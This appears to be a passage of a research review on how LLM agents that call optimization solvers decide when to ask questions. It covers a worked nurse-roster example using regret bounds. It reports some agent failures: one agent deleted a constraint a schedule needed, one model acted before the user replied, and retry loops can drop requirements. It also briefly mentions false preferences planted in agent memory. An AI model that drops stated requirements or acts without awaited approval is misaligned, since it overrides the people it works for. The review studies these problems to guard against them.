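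The scores for complete answers are harder to interpret, because many failures had little to do with whether a model knows when to ask. Under the original prompt, Astra correctly decided to relax a constraint all 720 times, but every answer failed the full check because it left the resulting solution out of a field that the checker required and the prompt did not consistently specify. In a follow-up test, the checker rejected 501 of Gemini's 540 first responses because of formatting marks around the answer.

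### Agents that miss what is missing

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested agents in an online shop and a simulated household, and found that they asked much less. He removed details from half the requests, such as a product's colour or the place where an object should go. The agent could ask for clarification at any step, and if it asked when details were missing, it received the full request.

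The usual prompt has the agent give a single confidence score at each step. Matsnev points out that a low score could mean either that the next action is difficult or that the request is unclear. His prompt has the agent rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately. If the uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

The table shows how often agents asked. The last column follows from the precision, recall and accuracy that Matsnev reports.

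| Model and setting | Prompt | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, shop | One score | 9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.1, shop | Two scores | 11% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1, household | One score | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, household | Two scores | 48% | 3% |
| GLM-4.7, shop | One score | 30% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7, shop | Two scores | 83% | 39% |

In the shop, GPT-5.1 failed to ask questions on about nine in ten incomplete requests, but it did ask on about a quarter of the complete ones, so reluctance to ask does not fully explain its errors. Perhaps the agent can easily find some product that satisfies a vague request but may find nothing that matches a detailed one. In the household, the second score made GPT-5.1 much better at telling incomplete requests from complete ones, while GLM-4.7 asked more often about both kinds.

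Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the rate at which GPT-5.1 asked about incomplete household requests from 48% to 4%. No threshold was best for every model.

Asking more often did not reliably help agents complete more tasks. GPT-5.1's success rate in the modified shop fell from 24.5% with one score to 13.6% with two. Matsnev suggests that the extra assessment uses up reasoning the agent needs for the task. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

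### Training a model to ask useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate language model to do the asking. It reads the result of each tool call that a customer-service agent makes, then either puts a question to the user or stays silent. The reward for a question Q with answer A is

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)],

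where G is the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and P is the probability the model gives to the text of the goal. Silence earns zero, so a question that makes the goal look less likely is worse than none. During training, the average reward passed 0.15, which means that a question and its answer made each token of the goal about 16% more probable. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, since otherwise a vague question would have earned the same reward.

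Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the agent's success rate. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and raised the rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. It improved all five agents it was tested with, by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 points, although their figures for the individual agents average 3.4. Most of the gain came from the airline test, which has only 50 tasks, so the average improvement there of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three more tasks completed.

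Missing information also seems to have caused few of the failures. When the agent in the first test received the user's full intent at the start, it still succeeded only 18% of the time.

Extra questions can lower an agent's success rate even when the user answers them all. As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions allowed, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

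The reward is also limited for solvers because it counts any information about the goal, even if it would not change the solution. In the factory example, an agent would earn a reward for learning the exact penalty for late food II even if the manager had already said it was at least 1 yuan, which is enough to determine the solution.

### Showing a solution instead of asking

An agent can also show a provisional solution and let the person react to it. Drossman and colleagues tested this in 3,488 simulated conversations about start times for ten schools. Each decision-maker was a language model playing a parent, principal, administrator or transport coordinator. Its prompt contained a utility function with three parts: its own school's start time, a limit on how many students start at once, and a limit on the average change from current times. It had to express these concerns in ordinary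 language without revealing the function.

The best agent tested reached a schedule with the highest possible utility in 65.1% of conversations. When it received one message and replied once, its success rate fell to 16.7%, or to 26.3% if the decision-maker was told to share everything relevant at the outset.

Some of this difference comes from the scoring. Conversations lasted 6.5 turns on average and the score was for the best schedule seen, so the agent had several attempts. The decision-maker could check every proposed schedule against its utility function, so it could recognize the best one without error. Drossman and colleagues attribute the gap to "genuine preference discovery", but the simulated decision-makers had their preferences in their prompts from the start and could discover only which combinations were feasible.

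The comparison between the four agent designs is more convincing because each was tested on the same 436 decision-makers. All four designs used GPT-4.1. The score is the share of the highest possible utility that a design achieved.

| Design | Average score | Best schedule reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| With a description of the problem and a basic model | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
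| With solver output also converted into a readable schedule | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| With four fixed tools instead of free-form code | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

In one conversation, the agent that wrote free-form code offered to leave some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal agreed to continue. The agent then removed the requirement for one school, which made the schedule useless. The agent with fixed tools could not do this, because its tools can only fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weights, cap crowding or disruption, or undo an earlier constraint. But these tools closely match the three parts of the utility functions, so the test favours them. With GPT-5, the success rates were closer, at 63.3% for the fixed tools and 44.7% for the general chatbot.

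The results also depend on how helpful the simulated person is. The best design succeeded 76.1% of the time when decision-makers spoke precisely and received detailed feedback on each schedule, but 44.0% of the time when they spoke vaguely and learned only whether a schedule was the best possible. Simulations like this are good for comparing designs and finding errors, but these decision-makers, as with the simulated users in earlier sections, have fixed preferences and never get tired.

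*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a similar agent built at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The agent turns a request such as "find a solution between 2 and 3" into weights, priorities or targets for an existing solver, then shows one solution and explains how it interpreted the request. In the paper's test, the simulated decision-maker was not given its utility function and learned about it only by having solutions scored.

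Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two older interactive methods. In the reference-point method, the person sets a target for each objective. In NIMBUS, the person states which objectives to improve, keep or allow to worsen.

| Method | Solutions viewed per run, on average | Best solution found, linear utility | Best solution found, non-linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoChat | 5 to 7 | 41 of 120 runs | 29 of 120 runs |
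| NIMBUS | 11 to 21 | 42 of 120 runs | 38 of 120 runs |
| Reference point | 9 to 25 | 47 of 120 runs | 56 of 120 runs |

With ParetoChat, the simulated decision-maker inspected far fewer solutions but found the best one less often, especially with non-linear utilities. This was partly because it stopped early. When Ceyhan told the decision-maker to continue for at least 15 rounds on problems with three objectives and a linear utility, it found the best solution in 9 of 30 runs instead of 1, after viewing about 11 solutions per run.

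On a real set of 349 orders and 284 couriers, ParetoChat interpreted a request for a balanced solution as equal weights on pickup delay, delivery delay and pickup travel time. When the user asked to minimize delivery delay, it gave that objective strict priority. But when the user asked to minimize pickup travel time, it gave that objective a weight of 1 and the others 0.1, so it interpreted the same kind of request in two different ways. Because ParetoChat explains its interpretation, the user at least has a chance to object.

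### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues found that agents ask too many questions, while Matsnev found that they often fail to ask. In SAILOR's tests, described in the previous section, language models also filled in missing numbers with poor guesses. Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies set up the decision whether to ask.

Li and colleagues' prompts state what is uncertain and offer four answers: act, ask about a preference, ask about the objective, or relax a constraint. The hard part is working out that the uncertainty makes no difference, and a model that doesn't do the calculation may ask to be safe. In Matsnev's shop, the agent isn't told that the colour is missing, so it has to notice this and guess whether the user cares. It can also always search or click instead of asking. A program that writes solver code in one go has no opportunity to ask.

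Matsnev and Li and colleagues also score agents differently. Matsnev's main measure, F1, combines the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that concerned incomplete requests. It doesn't directly reward leaving a complete request alone. An agent that always asks scores zero on Li and colleagues' pair score, but gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the requests are incomplete. Matsnev's method averaged an F1 of 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household.

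The same agent can make both kinds of error, as GPT-5.1 did in the shop, so telling an agent to ask more or less will not fix both. The model's age may also matter, since GPT-5.1 is considerably older than GPT-6 Astra and neither study tested both models.

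## A procedure for an agent that calls a solver

An agent that turns people's requests into solver calls can combine the earlier methods into one procedure. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, but apparently never the whole sequence, so the procedure is a proposal.

1. List every number, rule and goal in the model, and label each one as stated, inferred or guessed.
2. Separate the hard constraints from the preferences.
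3. Give the solver a set of objectives that covers what the decision-maker may want.
4. If no solution satisfies the hard constraints, propose a minimal correction and wait for a reply.
5. If one solution is optimal under every admissible objective, propose it.
6. Otherwise, find the solution with the smallest max regret, and its witness.
7. If that regret is too large to accept, turn the witness into a question, add the answer to the model and go back to step 3.
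8. Get approval before doing anything irreversible.

The agent checks feasibility before asking any question about preferences, because no answer about preferences can make an impossible request possible. Li and colleagues' rules for acting, asking and relaxing do not specify this order, since each of their tasks has only one source of uncertainty.

### Recording where each item came from

An item is stated if the request or its data contain it. It is inferred if the agent can point to something the person said or did that supports it, and guessed otherwise. Sadeghi and colleagues' program already sorts numbers into known and guessed, but it compares digits, so it can't match a 40 in the code with "forty" in the request.

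*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) applies a similar idea to every tool call an agent makes. Before the call runs, a program checks whether the tool suits the task, whether each parameter traces back to the request or to earlier results, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation. The paper compares this program with a language model that judged each action, averaging over 11 models. On sequences containing a faulty action, the error rate fell from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on the other. The program also interrupted fewer successful runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. Neither benchmark was about optimization, and a solver call can have hundreds of parameters to trace.

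A missing rule is harder to catch than a missing number, because there is nothing in the code to trace. Ge and colleagues have a language model keep a list of open gaps under six headings, one of which is whether a rule is hard or soft. They tested this on 100 incomplete requests with a simulated user. With multiple-choice questions, the agent asked about every important missing requirement in 67.5% of runs, compared with 50.6% for a simpler agent. But it needed ten questions per run, compared with 2.4 for the simpler agent. With open-ended questions, it asked about every important missing requirement in only 53.8% of runs and stopped too early in 40.6%. The program lets the model stop while gaps are still open, and it never uses a solver to check which gaps matter.

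IBM's *CHUK MCP Solver* lets language models call OR-Tools, and two sample conversations in its documentation show what labels could catch. In one, a user asks for the cheapest mix of language models to process 10,000 texts and 2,000 images. The sample answer sends 2,000 of the texts to a model that costs three times as much per text as the one handling the rest. Perhaps the agent assumed that some texts needed a better model, but the user never said so.

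In the other, a user wants to minimize cost "but keep latency under 50ms". The sample translation turns this limit into a second objective, with cost as priority 1 and latency as priority 2. In the tool's format, a larger number means higher priority, so the program, taken literally, would minimize latency first. These are only illustrations, but both mistakes would be easy to miss in a long program.

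The table shows how far the evidence for each step goes.

| Steps | Closest tests | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | Sadeghi and colleagues on numbers, She and colleagues on tool calls | Labels on whole constraints and objectives |
| 2. Hard or soft | Ge and colleagues, with a simulated user | Real users |
| 3, 5 and 6. Sets of objectives and regret | Boutilier and colleagues, with utility models built by people | Sets written by a language model |
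| 4. Corrections | Li and colleagues on small problems, Fouilhé and colleagues on explaining conflicts to people | Using labels to choose a correction |
| 7. Questions | Viappiani and Boutilier, with simulated users | A language model putting these questions to real people |
| 8. Approval | She and colleagues, on general tool calls | Approval rules that use a solver's regret bound |

*LAPPI* comes closest to testing the early steps with real people. In its trip-planning study, a language model helped users choose candidate items, score them and set constraints. The resulting plans outperformed those from a conventional method and from prompting alone, although the solver received only one fixed set of scores.

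### What the tool call should return

| | Ordinary call | Proposed call |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Variables, hard constraints, one objective and a time limit | The same, plus a range for each unknown number, the person's answers so far, a label for each item and the largest acceptable regret |
| Output | A status, one solution and its value | The same, plus bounds on max regret, the witness, the assumptions that change the answer, and any conflicting constraints with possible corrections |

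Existing tools provide some of this. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools. *JAOT MCP Server* (avallavall) describes one of the most complete, which gives agents 34 tools.

| Output | IBM's tool | JAOT | Proposed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints that limit the solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
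| Minimal set of conflicting constraints | General explanation | Yes | Yes, with corrections |
| Effect of changing a limit | No | Yes, by re-solving | Yes, for inferred and guessed items |
| Cost of overruling one decision | No | Yes, under one objective | Yes, under every admissible objective |
| Regret bound and witness | No | No | Yes |

IBM's tool accepts several objectives, but the caller has to fix the priority and weight of each. JAOT calculates "decision regret" by reversing one yes-or-no decision and solving again. If the objective is right, this shows how much worse the result is when the caller overrules the solver. The regret bound in the proposed call instead covers cases where the solver's choice is poor because the objective is wrong.

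Building the proposed call would mostly mean combining existing parts. *pyoptexplain* (2026) points out that solvers already report sensitivity and conflicts, but through different interfaces, so practitioners must combine the results by hand. The search for a witness is an ordinary optimization problem.

An agent that can run Python could also write the regret calculation itself. *CP-Agent* (2025) takes this general approach, using one tool for running code instead of specialized modelling tools. Version 4 of Stefan Szeider's *MCP Solver* does too, and it solved all 229 problems in two benchmarks with Claude Opus writing the programs. So a good model can probably write the loop correctly.

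There are still reasons to prefer a fixed call. In Drossman and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, an agent that could write free-form code removed a constraint the schedule needed, which the agent with fixed tools could not do. Szeider's *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (2025) also found that language models did better with fewer tools, which favours one call with a fuller answer over a separate tool for each field. The instructions for using the call could be packaged as an "agent skill", as NVIDIA does for its cuOpt solver.

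### One exchange from request to decision

A manager writes: "Do the November roster. Everyone needs 11 hours between shifts. Save what you can on agency staff, but people are fed up, so grant requests where possible."

Suppose the feasible rosters are again A, B and C, and each point for staff wishes stands for ten granted requests. Roster A then saves $12,000 and grants 10 requests, B saves $9,000 and grants 30, and C saves $5,000 and grants 50. The unknown is v, the dollar value of one granted request to the manager. Using v instead of a weight between 0 and 1 puts regret in dollars, so the manager can judge whether it matters.

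The agent records the following items:

| Item | Type | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours between shifts | Hard constraint | Stated | The request |
| Savings and granted requests both count | Preference | Stated | The request |
| At most four night shifts in a row | Hard constraint | Inferred | Every roster this year |
| v is at least $100 | Preference | Inferred | In October the manager paid $100 for cover so that a nurse could have a day off |
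| v is at most $300 | Preference | Guessed | None |

At v = $100 the best roster is A, and at v = $300 it is C, so there is no shared optimum. The tool returns:

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Solution | B |
| Max regret | $2,000 |
| Witness | C, if v is $300 |
| Assumption that changes the answer | The upper limit on v. If it were above $350, C would have the smallest max regret. |
| Assumption that makes no difference | The limit on night shifts |
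| Conflicting constraints | None |

Based on the witness, the agent could ask "B or C?" If the manager picks C, then v is at least $200 and C is optimal. If the manager picks B, then v is between $100 and $200, and A and B both have a max regret of $1,000. The agent can therefore try replacing B with A, using Viappiani and Boutilier's method for improving a question. "A or C?" is better because the max regret is $500 after either answer.

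So the agent asks whether the manager would rather save $12,000 and grant 10 requests or save $5,000 and grant 50, and adds that the manager can say if neither is acceptable. The manager picks the second option, C, so v is at least $175. C now has the smallest max regret, $500, and the witness is B at v = $175. The guessed upper limit no longer matters, because C is the best roster whenever v is above $200.

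Another question could remove the remaining regret, but if v is equally likely to be anywhere from $175 to $300, knowing it exactly would be worth only $50 on average. The agent stops asking and proposes roster C. It tells the manager that B would be better, by up to $500, if a granted request is worth less than $200 to them. The manager approves C and the agent publishes it.

### When the request is impossible

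Suppose the manager had also insisted on saving at least $10,000 and granting at least 40 requests, and no roster does both. An agent that treats this as a coding error may keep rewriting the program until something runs, perhaps by dropping one of the requirements. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a modelling agent with such a retry loop, acknowledges that retrying is counterproductive when the requirements contradict each other. It proposes a classifier to separate these cases from modelling errors.

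The agent could use the labels for part of this job. The tool returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the agent compares each one with its source. If one is a guess or a mistranslation, the agent can correct it or ask about it. If the person stated all of them and they were translated correctly, only the person can decide what to give up. In Szeider's 2025 system, a separate review agent does a similar check when the solver finds no solution, looking for constraints that the request does not justify. It sees only the request, the model and the result, so the earlier conversation can't affect its review.

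Removing whole constraints can hide a good compromise. The two minimal correction sets here are the savings requirement, whose removal leads to C, and the requests requirement, whose removal leads to A. But B misses the savings target by only $1,000 and the requests target by only 10, so the tool should also report how far each constraint would have to move. Commercial solvers can already do this by adding "slack" variables, which let constraints be broken for a penalty, according to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025). The same paper describes OptiChat, which explains conflicts in ordinary language and changes the model based on the user's feedback. The slack penalties are themselves preferences, so they need labels too.

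### Signs of failure

The first sign is that the recommendation depends on a guessed number. The tool tests this by solving the problem again with other plausible values for each guess and reporting where the recommendation changes. In the example, it changed at $350, close to the guessed limit of $300. If the agent had not asked a question, it would have recommended B largely because of a number it had made up. Guesses can also matter in combination, so the tool should vary several at once.

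The agent can also check whether a question could change the decision by running the solver once for each possible answer before asking. If the same solution is best every time, and its max regret stays the same, the agent should normally drop the question. The exception is a question that is useful only together with another, as with the courier's evening delivery and assembly. This test checks whether the decision changes, unlike the ranking that made almost no difference in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiments. Whether the test would do better with real users is unknown.

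If a manager accepts everything, the agent learns very little. Approving C when it is the only roster offered shows only that C is acceptable, which doesn't establish that a request is worth $200. The agent should therefore update v only after the manager chooses between real alternatives. To check whether the manager is reading the options, it can occasionally repeat a choice with the order reversed, or include a roster that is worse than B in every respect, such as one that saves $8,000 and grants 20 requests. A manager who picks that roster over B has probably misread the options or cares about something the model leaves out. These checks try the manager's patience, so they are best kept for high-stakes decisions.

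The hardest failure to detect is an admissible set that excludes what the person wants, because max regret does not measure it. Two signs are contradictory answers and manual changes that no value of v can explain. Every question should have a "none of these" option. When Ge and colleagues' simpler agent offered three answers and a space for corrections, none of the three fitted in 132 of 1,129 cases. When the user had to pick the closest answer, the agent recovered all the important requirements in 44.7% of runs, compared with 50.6% when corrections were possible. If the person rejects every option, the agent should ask why and add a feature or widen a range, even if this raises the regret bound.

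### Solver time

A regret calculation needs many solver runs, and checking the assumptions needs more. Szeider's 2025 system waits for the solver to finish, with a 30-second limit in its tests. For longer problems, he suggests one tool that starts the solver in the background and another that reports its progress. The language model will probably be a minor expense. Drossman and colleagues spent $800 on 3,488 conversations, about 23 cents each.

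If time runs out, the safe figure for the tool to report is the upper bound on max regret. Suppose the search for a witness has found a rival that could be $1,800 better than the proposed roster, and has proved that no rival could be more than $2,200 better. The max regret is then between $1,800 and $2,200, so the tool should report $2,200. Existing tools return the information needed for this; IBM's, for example, gives the gap between the best solution found and the best still possible. When there is time for only a few runs, the agent can use the midpoint rule and calculate the max regret of the result.

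### What the agent has authority to do

Delegating a roster involves several permissions, which the agent should record separately. The agent may be allowed to settle any doubt worth less than $200 without asking, but not to loosen a constraint or publish anything. The manager's authority also has limits. If the 11-hour rest period is a legal requirement, the agent shouldn't offer to shorten it, even if that would be the smallest correction.

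Before an irreversible step, ordinary code should check that the manager has approved this exact roster, and any later change to the roster should cancel the approval. The check is needed because language models don't always wait for a reply. In a follow-up by Li and colleagues, models had to ask a question or propose a correction, receive a reply and then act. GPT-6 Astra completed 99.07% of 540 tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5 often failed by giving its final action before the reply arrived. A check in code would prevent this, but it would not help if the manager approves everything, since the earlier calculation showed that waiting for such approval is worth no more than acting at once.

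### Preferences remembered from earlier tasks

The agent should store the manager's answer and the options it compared, rather than the chosen roster or the regret bound. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that a small regret for one set of options doesn't mean the weights are accurate. Suppose December has two feasible rosters. D saves $10,000 and grants 20 requests, and E saves $4,000 and grants 50. If v is still between $175 and $300, E has the smaller max regret, but at $750 it exceeds November's bound of $500. The stored answer is still useful, because without it both rosters would have a max regret of $3,000.

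Putting a summary of past choices in the prompt may not work well. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested personal agents that had to choose the skill each user preferred. Agents with the user's history or statistics in the prompt kept making mistakes at a nearly constant rate. Small estimators fitted to each user's choices gave the best results. When a user named a skill explicitly, the request overrode the estimator. An agent that calls a solver can naturally include such an estimate in the range or distribution of v.

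A remembered preference should count as inferred in a new task, even if the person originally stated it. November's answer came from a manager whose staff were fed up, and by December they may be happier. Someone else may also have planted a false preference in the agent's memory. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies how to tell outdated preferences from planted ones and gives a rule for when to ask. In effect, the agent should ask if its chance of being wrong without asking is greater than the chance that the answer is wrong plus the burden of the question, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. If the old answer has a 20% chance of being out of date and the other two figures are 5% each, the agent should ask.

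This rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is too simple for a solver. The agent can first run the solver with and without the remembered answer. If both runs give the same recommendation and the same acceptable regret bound, the agent doesn't need to confirm the answer. In December, the remembered answer is the only reason to prefer E, so the agent should ask the manager again.
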